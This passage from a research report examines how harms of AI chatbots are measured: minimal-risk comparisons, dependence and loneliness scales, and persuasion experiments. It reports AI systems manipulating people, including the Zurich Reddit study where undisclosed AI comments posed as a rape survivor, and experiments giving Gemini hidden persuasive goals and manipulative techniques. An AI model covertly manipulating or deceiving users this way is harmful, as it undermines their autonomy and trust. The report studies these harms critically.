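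The orange drink is a comparison from daily life, and it gave the board a figure it could check. Levine and colleagues report that boards don't often seem to base their decisions on such data. The researchers still wouldn't want a stricter legal definition of minimal risk, because some ambiguity protects against inflexible decisions.

### A method for grading and comparing harms

Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, propose a more systematic comparison. They argue that boards rely on intuition, which makes familiar procedures seem safer than they are. They also cite evidence that some boards had as little as eight minutes to review a new study. They suggest that specialist committees assess common procedures once, leaving local boards to check whether the result fits their own circumstances.

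A committee using the method first lists the possible harms of a procedure. It assigns each harm to one of seven levels of magnitude and estimates its likelihood. It then compares that likelihood with the likelihood of an equally serious harm in an accepted activity. If no harm is more likely than its counterpart, the procedure is no riskier than the activity.

To choose the level, the committee considers how the harm feels, how long it lasts, the burden of treating it, and whether it interferes with daily activities and life goals. It also considers how well people can adapt and how hard adapting is. Rid and colleagues refined the scale with advice from 43 international experts, among others. The table shows some of their examples and the activities they used for comparison:

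| Level | Mental or cognitive example | Physical harm used for comparison | Likelihood per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Bruise in daily life | About 100,000 |
| Small | None | Common cold | About 22,000 |
| Moderate | Moderate insomnia for a month | Broken or dislocated bone in a surfing contest | About 70 |
| Significant | None | Torn knee ligament at sports practice | About 8 |
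| Major | Psychotic episode | Loss of a finger in a day of service work | About 0.008 |
| Severe | Major depression over decades | Paraplegia from a day of skiing | About 0.03 |
| Catastrophic | Severe dementia | Death on a riskier car trip | About 0.2 |

Rid and colleagues conclude that the allergy skin test that divided the chairs is minimal risk. Fewer than a quarter of them had rated it that way. A moderate or severe allergic reaction occurs in two to five people per 100,000, less often than the broken bones and torn ligaments it is compared with. The researchers found only one report of a death. A liver biopsy exceeds minimal risk because up to 40 people per 100,000 die from it, compared with 0.2 per 100,000 on the car trip.

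This method avoids one of the main faults of the risk matrix because the committee never multiplies the levels, which are only ordinal. It compares likelihoods only between harms at the same level, so it doesn't need to know how many bruises are as bad as a broken bone.

The method also covers psychological harms. It rates a psychotic episode as highly as the loss of a finger, and long-term depression as highly as paraplegia. Anxiety before a liver biopsy counts as a small harm that affects about 31% of patients. But all the daily-life harms used for comparison are physical, so a committee that wanted to know whether a study causes more insomnia than ordinary life would have to compare the insomnia with broken bones from surfing. This comparison is legitimate if the two harms are equally bad, but only the committee's judgement supports that.

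The scale has no examples of social or economic harm, because Rid and colleagues think such harms depend too much on context. The examples also assume a healthy, average adult, so a committee would have to rate harms to lonely or mentally ill users separately.

The method can be applied to the companion app from earlier sections, which makes one user in 1,000 severely dependent each year, or 100 per 100,000. If a committee rates this as a "significant" harm, like a torn knee ligament, a year with the app is more than 12 times as risky as one sports practice. But someone who trains 100 times a year has a yearly risk of about 800 per 100,000, eight times the app's. The committee therefore has to match the length of exposure as well as the level of harm, which is the same problem with units that the matrix has. It also has to decide whether sport, which has large benefits of its own, is the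 right comparison.

### How much distress participants report

Researchers can develop better psychological comparators by asking participants how upset the study made them and comparing this with the upsets of ordinary life. A group at the University of New Mexico did so after a dispute with its own board, which assumed that questions about trauma and sex posed more than minimal risk. In *‘Sensitive’-Topics Research*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, the group writes that running a study seemed the only way to satisfy the board.

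*Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards* (Yeater, Miller and colleagues, 2012) assigned 504 undergraduates either to questionnaires about topics such as rape, childhood sexual abuse and casual sex, or to tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning. The tests served as the "routine psychological examinations" in the federal definition of minimal risk. Students who answered the trauma and sex questions reported slightly more negative emotion than those who took the tests, but average negative emotion was very low in both groups. They also reported more positive emotion and greater benefits, and found the study less mentally taxing. Both groups rated ordinary life stressors as more distressing than the study.

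This is a direct test of the federal standard, and the surveys met it. The result applies most clearly to undergraduates who answer questions once, and less clearly to patients in treatment for trauma or to distress that begins a week later.

Many other studies use the Reactions to Research Participation Questionnaire, which Newman and colleagues introduced in 2001. Its revised form has 23 statements that participants rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They cover reasons for taking part, personal benefits, emotional reactions, drawbacks and an overall judgement of the study. Separating emotional reactions from drawbacks helps boards avoid mistaking tears for harm, since a person can cry during an interview and still be glad they did it.

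*Does It Hurt to Ask?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, combined results from 70 samples of participants in trauma research, about 74,000 people in total. Participants reported some immediate distress, but it was not extreme. People with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder tended to report more of it. In general, participants still found the research a positive experience and did not regret taking part.

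Together, these studies are strong evidence that boards have overestimated the harm of asking about trauma, but they don't show that psychological research is harmless in general. Most of the participants had agreed to answer questions about things that had already happened to them, whereas a chatbot that reproaches a user for leaving creates a new experience. The questionnaires would also miss harms that people don't notice, such as dependence in a contented user.

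### Facebook and Reddit

In two experiments on online platforms, researchers skipped the usual consent procedure. In one, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 to test whether emotions spread through social networks. It hid a share of the posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and a slightly higher number of negative words.

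The paper on Facebook's experiment treated acceptance of the company's data-use policy as informed consent. Nobody asked users whether they wanted to take part, and nobody debriefed them. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rule.

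A board might well have rated the experiment as minimal risk. Facebook already chose which posts people saw, and a gloomier news feed for a week is within the range of normal life. The board could then have considered waiving consent, with an explanation to users afterwards. But the minimal-risk standard applies to each participant, so the rating would be the same for 689,003 people as for 50. The researchers argued that such a small effect matters at Facebook's scale, where it could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A board has no rule for adding up effects like these, just as the matrix has none for the companion app's 2 million mild cases.

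The second experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich broke the forum's rules by posting more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. In some comments, the AI posed as a person with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, an AI model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

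A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as fully as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over and complained in April 2025. They said the university replied that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

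The claim of minimal risk isn't absurd if the benchmark is daily life on Reddit, where strangers often lie about who they are. But the comparison leaves out the moderators' objection that researchers had deceived and tried to influence people without their consent. The US system addresses this kind of harm, a process harm, mainly through consent and the protection of participants' rights rather than through the risk rating. An AI company that adopted only the rating would therefore miss much of what boards do about manipulation.

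### What carries over to deployed chatbots

Comparators carry over fairly well to AI systems. A company could ask whether its companion app causes more distress or withdrawal than other things people do when they are lonely, such as watching television or using a dating app. This doesn't require converting dependence into deaths, but someone still has to decide which activities are acceptable comparators, because comparison with a harmful activity such as online gambling would make the app look quite safe.

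Monitoring could work better for a product than for a study. If severe dependence affects one user in 1,000 each year, and the risk is the same every week, a four-week study of 100 chatbot users has less than a 1% chance of including a case. At that rate, the app with 10 million users has 10,000 cases a year, so a well-designed survey of a large sample could find some of them. The company would also have to survey people who have stopped using the app, since they may include those it hurt most.

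Companies could also use stopping rules. Before launching a feature that discourages users from saying goodbye, a company could give it to a random half of new users and commit to removing it if their signs of dependence exceed the other half's by a set margin. A company can remove a feature from every phone within hours, much faster than a manufacturer can recall heating pads. Withdrawing a whole companion is harder because the loss may distress people who depend on it, so the company would need something like a distress protocol for them.

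Research standards for informed consent are hard to apply to AI apps. Study participants get a description of the foreseeable risks and a contact for questions, while app users typically tap "accept" on terms that few people read. Users, like participants, can leave at any time, but an app that causes dependence makes leaving harder. Companies that sell subscriptions also normally earn more the longer users stay, an incentive that would worry a board if a researcher had it.

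Exposure to a product has no natural limit either. The psychologist's study lasts four weeks and involves 100 screened adults whom the staff know by name. A companion app may have millions of unscreened users, some of whom will talk to it every day for years. A board's finding that four weeks of use is safe would be weak evidence that years of use are safe.

Finally, a company usually doesn't have to ask a board for approval. The federal rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it generally covers only work with a federal connection. A psychologist with a federal grant who wants to test two goodbye messages on 100 volunteers has to submit the plan for review or show that it is exempt. The rule doesn't require a company to do either before testing the same messages on a million users to see which one keeps them talking longer.

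## Which questionnaires measure dependence and social withdrawal, and how well validated are they?

Most researchers measure dependence on AI chatbots with a questionnaire, or scale, in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". More than a dozen of these scales now exist. Researchers can use the better ones to rank users and compare groups, but none has an established score above which a user counts as harmed.

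### How researchers build and check a scale

The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) measures how emotionally close people feel to a chatbot. To develop it, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026, *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*) interviewed 52 users recruited through Chinese social media, 35 of whom described their relationship with a chatbot as romantic. They turned the interviews into 51 statements, called items, for people to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). After three experts judged whether each item was clear and relevant, the researchers dropped two items.

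The next step was factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items that people answer in similar ways. Someone who would be upset if a chatbot forgot them probably also fears losing access to it, so items about those two feelings should fall into the same group, or factor. Using answers from 237 users, Chen and colleagues kept 20 items in four factors: emotional realism (the feeling that the relationship is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The same four factors fit the answers of another 237 users acceptably, and much better than a single factor did. But researchers choose the factors' names after reading the items, so a factor called "dependence" could consist mostly of items that measure enthusiasm.

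Researchers often check reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when each person answers the items consistently. A common minimum is 0.7, and the HAABI reaches 0.905. But nobody in the study filled it in twice, so this figure doesn't show whether a user would get a similar score a week later. The researchers also removed every item where agreeing indicated a weaker bond, because those items formed a separate group. People who tend to agree with any statement will therefore appear to have a strong bond.

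Validity is harder to establish. For convergent validity, scores should correlate with measures of related things. HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with anxious attachment to AI, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. They correlated more strongly with the share of a user's conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with the time spent chatting each day (0.27), which suggests that the scale measures more than heavy use. Average scores were 2.23 among people who saw the chatbot as a tool or assistant and 4.17 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. This difference is large, but it is weak evidence of validity because someone who calls a chatbot their partner will obviously agree with items about romance.

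Predictive validity would be more useful to a risk assessor. A dependence scale has it if people with high scores are more likely to lose sleep, drop their friends or fail to quit in the following months. Chen and colleagues measured everything at the same time, so they couldn't test this. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of 37 studies of problematic AI use, found that most of them also collected data at only one point in time.

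A scale should also work the same way for different groups. If men score higher than women, the men may be more dependent, or they may understand the items differently. Researchers can check whether the items form the same factors in both groups, and whether men and women with the same level of dependence give the same answers. The HAABI's respondents were Chinese speakers with an average age of 23, and its developers warn that the four factors may not hold in other cultures.

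Some scales have a cut-off, a score above which a person probably has a problem. Researchers usually set one by comparing scores with an independent judgement, such as a clinician's interview. Even a good cut-off can overstate how common a rare problem is. Suppose one user in 1,000 is severely dependent, and a questionnaire flags 90% of these users but also 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag nine of the ten dependent ones and about 500 others. A company that counted everyone above the cut-off would report a rate of about 5%, roughly fifty times the true one.

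### The main scales

Many dependence scales adapt older questionnaires about other technologies. According to *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a critical review, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale modifies items from smartphone addiction scales, and the five-item AI Dependence Scale adapts general measures of technology addiction. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew on theories of problematic internet use as well as interviews.

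Other scales, such as the Affective Dependence Scale, come from research on human relationships. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) used items from this scale that name chatbots instead of people. One item describes an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot distances itself from the user, but it is unclear what a chatbot would have to do to become distant. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes a more careful adaptation for adolescents. The researchers rewrote items that sounded too romantic, and five experts rated the new items highly. These ratings show that the wording is sensible, but not that a high score means the same thing for a chatbot as for a romantic partner.

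The table compares eight scales. None has an established clinical cut-off.

| Scale | Subject | Respondents | Items | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale, adapted to chatbots | Emotional need for a chatbot | 290 US users aged 18 to 25 | 6 in Milton's version | Agreement rises moderately with calling oneself dependent |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, loss of control, impaired functioning | 1,040 Taiwanese adults; 391 adults for the Turkish version | 11 | Stable on retesting; higher scores go with depression and more use |
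| AI Dependence Scale | General dependence on AI | Adolescents; also Milton's 290 users | 5 | Agreement rises moderately with calling oneself dependent |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | Uncontrolled use, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification, negative effects | Chinese college students | 20 | Four factors held in a new sample |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Excessive trust, compulsive use, difficulty coping without chatbots | University students | 8 | One factor explains about 58% of the variation in answers |
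| Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale | Anxious and avoidant attachment to AI | 474 Chinese users | 7 | Both parts relate to the HAABI as expected |
| HAABI | Strength and type of emotional bond | 673 Chinese users | 20 | Four factors held in a second sample; scores differ by type of relationship |
| Machine companionship scale | Companionship that users find positive | 467 and 249 UK and US adults | 12 | Two factors held in a second sample, with mixed fit |

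The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is among the best validated of the dependence scales. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review that identified at least seven instruments, reports that people's scores were stable when they took it again and that the Turkish version kept all 11 items. The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is less well validated. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, which used this scale, states that it has no clinical cut-off and that researchers should read scores as points on a continuum.

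The scale in *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) measures companionship rather than dependence. It defines companionship as a coordinated connection that develops over time and that people value for its own sake and experience as positive. The first of its two factors covers fulfilment and self-improvement, and the second covers being together and caring for each other. Banks expected people who scored high on the first factor to have weaker practical motives for using the chatbot, but they had much stronger ones. One index of misfit was 0.098, above the limit of 0.08 set for the HAABI. These results leave some doubt about what the first factor measures. Because the scale defines companionship as positive, it can't be used alone to look for harm.

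Several other scales separate practical dependence from emotional dependence. LLM-D12 scores instrumental and relational dependency separately. AIDep-22 measures emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, along with loss of control. This separation is useful because a programmer who can't work without a chatbot has a different problem from a widower who would grieve if he lost one. The Generative AI Dependency Scale instead combines a general theory of behavioural dependence with self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others.

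Results are hard to compare because studies use so many different scales. Eight of the 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* did not explicitly define the problem they studied. Ten used questionnaires their researchers had written, and only three of these ten included a factor analysis. One study might therefore report that 10% of students are dependent and another 30%, even if both groups are equally dependent.

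### Loneliness and contact with other people

To measure social harm, researchers mostly add general scales that don't mention AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults that used two of them. The ULS-8, an eight-item loneliness scale, measures how isolated people feel, and a separate scale measures their contact with family and friends. Researchers need both because people can feel lonely despite frequent contact or be content with very little. Banks used a three-item loneliness scale and a measure of whether people's need for connection was satisfied.

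People who have never used a chatbot can answer these scales, so researchers can compare users with non-users. The HAABI doesn't allow that comparison because a non-user has no bond to rate. But a general scale doesn't identify the cause of a change. If a user sees two fewer friends a month, the reason could be the chatbot, a new baby or a broken car.

Some dependence scales include items that directly address cause. One item in the questionnaire that Milton and colleagues used states that chatbots have damaged the respondent's relationships. But people may not know why a friendship faded, and a user who prefers the chatbot may not think of the loss as damage. The AI Attachment Scale from 2026 has a dimension called "social substitution", which comes closer to measuring withdrawal, but substitution isn't always harmful. For example, a nurse on night shifts who talks to a chatbot at 4 a.m.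 may not be using it in place of another person.

None of these scales includes reports from the people who might notice a user's withdrawal first. A sister or flatmate could say how often they now see the user and whether the withdrawal has hurt them too.

Another limitation is that ordinary users score close to the minimum on the dependence scales. After a week of chatbot use, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 1.20 for problematic use, where the minimum is also 1 (the paper gives the maximum as 4 in one place and 5 in another). Scores this low have little room to fall, so the scales could hardly detect a design change that made ordinary users less dependent.

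### The users who called themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues compared several of these scales with what users say about themselves. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used AI chatbots at least weekly. They recruited participants through an internal newsletter for interns and Prolific, a website for paid research. Participants described AI dependence in their own words, said whether they were dependent, and answered items from existing scales. Seventy-four somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent, yet their overall scores on every dependence scale were on the "disagree" side, like those of the other 216.

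These are the median answers to some of the items, in shortened form:

| Statement | Answer scale | Called themselves dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| I always need chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I rely too much on chatbots | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I am emotionally dependent on chatbots | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
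| I find it difficult to control my use | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbots have damaged my relationships | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the item about absorption had a median response on the "agree" side. Even among people who said they were dependent, the typical respondent denied relying too much on chatbots.

Their written answers help explain this. Participants associated dependence with using chatbots constantly, using them to save effort, and handing learning, decisions or emotional problems over to them. One student depended on AI to pass a maths class. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code noticed their skills fading. Another participant felt they had to consult a chatbot before making a decision, and several had begun to doubt their abilities. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship, such as talking to a favourite character.

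Self-described dependent users also used chatbots more often, typically several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other group, but their sessions were not longer. Milton and colleagues point out that laws requiring a reminder after three hours would miss this pattern. Someone who asks a chatbot forty short questions a day might never see the reminder.

The scales ranked people better than the low scores suggest. Agreement with the dependence items that separated the two groups correlated at 0.39 to 0.50 with how dependent people said they were. Scores and self-reports differed mainly in level, since people who felt more dependent tended to score higher but still fell in the half of the scale that suggests no problem. The middle of an answer scale has no clinical meaning, so a person who only slightly disagrees that they are losing control may already need help. Researchers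 would need an established cut-off to tell whether such a score is worrying.

There are good reasons to doubt the self-labels. Participants used their own definitions of dependence, so two people could both say yes and mean different things. The questionnaire also included the example of people depending on glasses to see, to avoid suggesting that all dependence is bad. This probably made the answers more honest, but it may also have encouraged people to call harmless habits dependence. People can also adopt such labels easily. In a study reported by the Greek newspaper To Vima, researchers suggested to Instagram users that frequent use might be an addiction, and most readily adopted that view, including many who had no symptoms.

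The scales mostly measure craving, distress and loss of control, while the participants were mostly worried about losing skills and confidence. No item in the survey covers whether the respondent can still write an essay alone. Milton and colleagues also removed overlapping items, added the word "chatbot" and standardized the answer options, so their scales differed somewhat from the versions that earlier researchers had validated.

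The scales most likely measured something different from what the participants described. If emotional dependence means a felt need that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life, the low scores may be right for most of the 74 participants. But they don't show that nothing was wrong, since a student who can no longer do maths may have lost something important without feeling distress. Milton and colleagues propose building new measures from users' experience, covering constant use, efficiency, delegation, fading skills, confidence and social connection. Scoring these separately would be safer than combining them into one total, because using a chatbot to save time is often sensible.

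An independent check could settle part of the question. For example, a clinician could interview the 74 people without seeing their scores, or the participants could go a week without chatbots and record their mood and what they were unable to do. The survey had no such check, so it can't show which of the two measures is more accurate.

### Addiction, attachment or neither

Researchers also disagree about whether high scorers have an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that it is premature to speak of "ChatGPT addiction". They found at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use, and too little evidence that users suffer serious consequences. Their criticism is strong because a questionnaire adapted from those criteria can classify enthusiasm as addiction. A similar questionnaire about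 running could classify keen runners as addicts because they think about running all day, feel irritable when injured and run further each year.

Supporters of the addiction view point to users who can't stop. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts about teenagers' chatbot use, in which researchers found all six standard components of behavioural addiction: inner conflict about using the chatbot, growing preoccupation with it, distress without it, a need for more of it, relapse after quitting, and use to improve mood. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a similar study of 334 Reddit posts, in which some people described harm to their work, studies or relationships, and one described physical stress and chest pain when not chatting with AI.

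These posts are convincing evidence that some people are in serious trouble, but weaker evidence for a distinct disorder, because finding six components across hundreds of posts doesn't mean any one person had all six. People who write about their chatbot use on such forums are also more likely than other users to be worried about it.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, defend the addiction framework on clinical grounds. They propose that intensive chatbot use can work like a behavioural addiction and, in vulnerable people, reinforce false beliefs and in rare cases contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their paper is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, so it mostly offers a hypothesis rather than testing one. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* goes further, stating that AI addiction is widely regarded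 as an emerging type of behavioural addiction, but acknowledges that the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, doesn't include it.

The newest evidence supports the sceptics. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, December 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that these studies didn't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead described a wide spectrum of involvement.

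Researchers dispute whether attachment theory applies to chatbots, because it began as a theory about infants and their carers. Psychologists expect an attached person to seek closeness to someone, turn to them for comfort and suffer when separated from them. Chatbot users may do all of these things, and many described grief when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2025. But Chen and colleagues, who developed the HAABI, think the theory fits chatbots only partly, because it assumes a conscious human partner. Distress at a loss also isn't an illness in itself. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) would reserve the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for people who repeatedly struggle to adjust their use of a particular AI companion and also have lasting, clinically significant distress or impaired functioning.

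*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* similarly says that dependence requires impaired control or functional harm, not just frequent use or personal importance. This is a sensible rule for a risk assessor, because a harm such as lost sleep is the same whether a psychiatrist calls its cause addiction, attachment or a bad habit. The sceptics' point is about diagnosis, and accepting it doesn't require dismissing serious cases. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that it is far too early for new chatbot diagnoses, but that clinicians should already ask patients with new or worsening symptoms about their chatbot use.

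The choice of framework affects which users a survey identifies. An addiction scale will pick up a student who keeps trying and failing to quit using AI, and an attachment scale will pick up a happily married man who is very fond of his chatbot. Both may miss a programmer whose skills are fading.

### What a score can add to a severity rating

Before a company uses one of these scales to rate severity in a risk matrix, it has to know whether a high score indicates harm. People who score high on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale tend to be more depressed, but people who score high on the HAABI tend to report more "flourishing", such as a sense of meaning and optimism, with a correlation of 0.53. The flourishing questions asked specifically how people felt after talking to their chatbot, so some of this correlation may reflect fondness for it. Still, Chen and colleagues intend the HAABI as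 a neutral measure, and a company that used it to measure harm could rate its most contented users as the most severely harmed.

Even on a scale that measures problems, equal scores can represent very different harms. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items, each rated from 1 to 4, so totals range from 11 to 44. (The review that describes the scale gives a maximum of 55, which would need five-point items.) A person who mildly disagrees with every item scores 22. Another person could also score 22 by strongly agreeing that chatbots cost them sleep, that they have lost interest in things they used to enjoy, and that they hide their use from their family, agreeing that they procrastinate because of chatbots, and strongly disagreeing with the other seven items. The second person clearly has a problem and the first probably doesn't, but their totals are the same because every item has the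 same weight.

Equal differences in score also may not represent equal differences in harm. A rise from 15 to 20 might mean a few more idle visits to a chatbot, while a rise from 35 to 40 might mean losing a job. As a guide to harm, the totals are therefore ordinal, like the ranks in a risk matrix. If a redesign lowers the average score from 20 to 18, the company can't conclude that it has removed 10% of the harm.

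Scores are more useful for comparisons, such as a randomized test of a feature that discourages users from saying goodbye. If users with the feature later score higher than those without it, the feature has probably increased whatever the scale measures. A high score can also help a clinician choose whom to interview, even though it is not a diagnosis.

An assessor may learn more from single items than from total scores. If 3% of a random sample of users agree that they regularly lose sleep because of a chatbot, the company has a rough estimate of how likely one specific harm is. Users may be wrong about the cause, and the company still has to decide how bad the lost sleep is.

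No scale for chatbot dependence has yet been shown to measure how much worse one level is than another. Researchers would have to link scores to something outside the questionnaire, such as days of work missed, friendships lost or a clinician's rating of how well the person functions. Until they do, an assessor who calls a score above 30 "critical" is making up the severity level, even if psychologists tested the items carefully.

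## How are manipulation and loss of autonomy measured?

Questionnaires are less useful for measuring manipulation than dependence, because people often don't notice that a chatbot is manipulating them. Researchers therefore mostly run experiments in which they give a chatbot a hidden goal, let people talk to it, count its manipulative messages, and check whether people's opinions and choices have changed. Loss of autonomy is harder to measure with such experiments, and the largest study related to it uses records of real conversations.

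### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one option without revealing its goal. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques (which they call "explicit steering"). For the other half, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering").

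Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3, invest a $1 bonus in their chosen strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. People "changed sides" if they started out opposed to the option that the cards or model favoured and ended up preferring it. People who started out neutral or in favour "became firmer" if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

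| Outcome | Cards | Model with non-explicit steering | Model with explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
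| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: took supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study reports these effects as odds ratios. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who did so divided by the number who didn't. In finance, these odds were 3.4 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards. The ratio was 2.1 in policy and 1.4 in health. The effects on behaviour were smaller. Only signing the petition and investing the bonus were reliably more common with the model than with the cards.

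These ratios depend on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and 58% of the people who read them became firmer in their opinion, compared with 17% of those who read the finance cards. The model's large effect in finance may be partly due to weak cards. In health, the model with non-explicit steering was less effective than the cards at making opinions firmer. Participants found it repetitive, and the researchers suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it dull to talk to.

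The results also varied by country. People in India were more likely than people in the UK and US to act on their opinions about policy and health, even though fewer of them became firmer in those opinions. Measuring only opinions would therefore have reversed the ranking of the countries.

### Why a count of attempts can't replace likelihood

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It detected at least one technique in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. But the two kinds of steering had almost the same effect on people, and none of the differences between them in the four policy outcomes was statistically significant.

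If a company used the share of manipulative replies as the likelihood in a risk matrix, it could replace the first version with the second and report a 70% reduction in risk, even though both versions changed about the same number of minds. The replacement would still be worthwhile if every attempt at manipulation is a wrong in itself, but it would reduce only the process harm.

A total also combines techniques that may work differently. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting, in which case guilt wasn't the reason they didn't change their minds.

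The count of manipulative techniques may be a better guide in other subjects. In the health experiments, 55% of people changed sides with explicit steering and 41% with non-explicit steering, so the instruction to manipulate seems to have made a difference. The researchers didn't count techniques in those experiments, so they can't tell whether more frequent manipulation was the reason.

The count is also uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below 0. If experts and the public can't agree on whether a borderline message is manipulative, a more accurate AI judge won't remove this uncertainty.

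### Why persuasion is not yet manipulation

The experiments also don't distinguish people who changed their minds because of a guilt trip from people who were convinced by a good argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, so a large change of opinion alone is not evidence of manipulation.

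An assessor who recorded every change of belief as harm would count people as harmed when a chatbot's facts weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that gave facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. A chatbot that announced its intention to persuade reduced it by about nine points, which was not detectably worse than the standard version. Only a chatbot told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument did clearly worse.

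Other cases are less clear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with expert human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Conversations about a UK policy typically lasted 14 minutes. People's agreement with the policy rose by about 13 points out of 100 after talking to AI and 8 after talking to a debater, compared with people who chatted about something non-political. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

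The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were only slightly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

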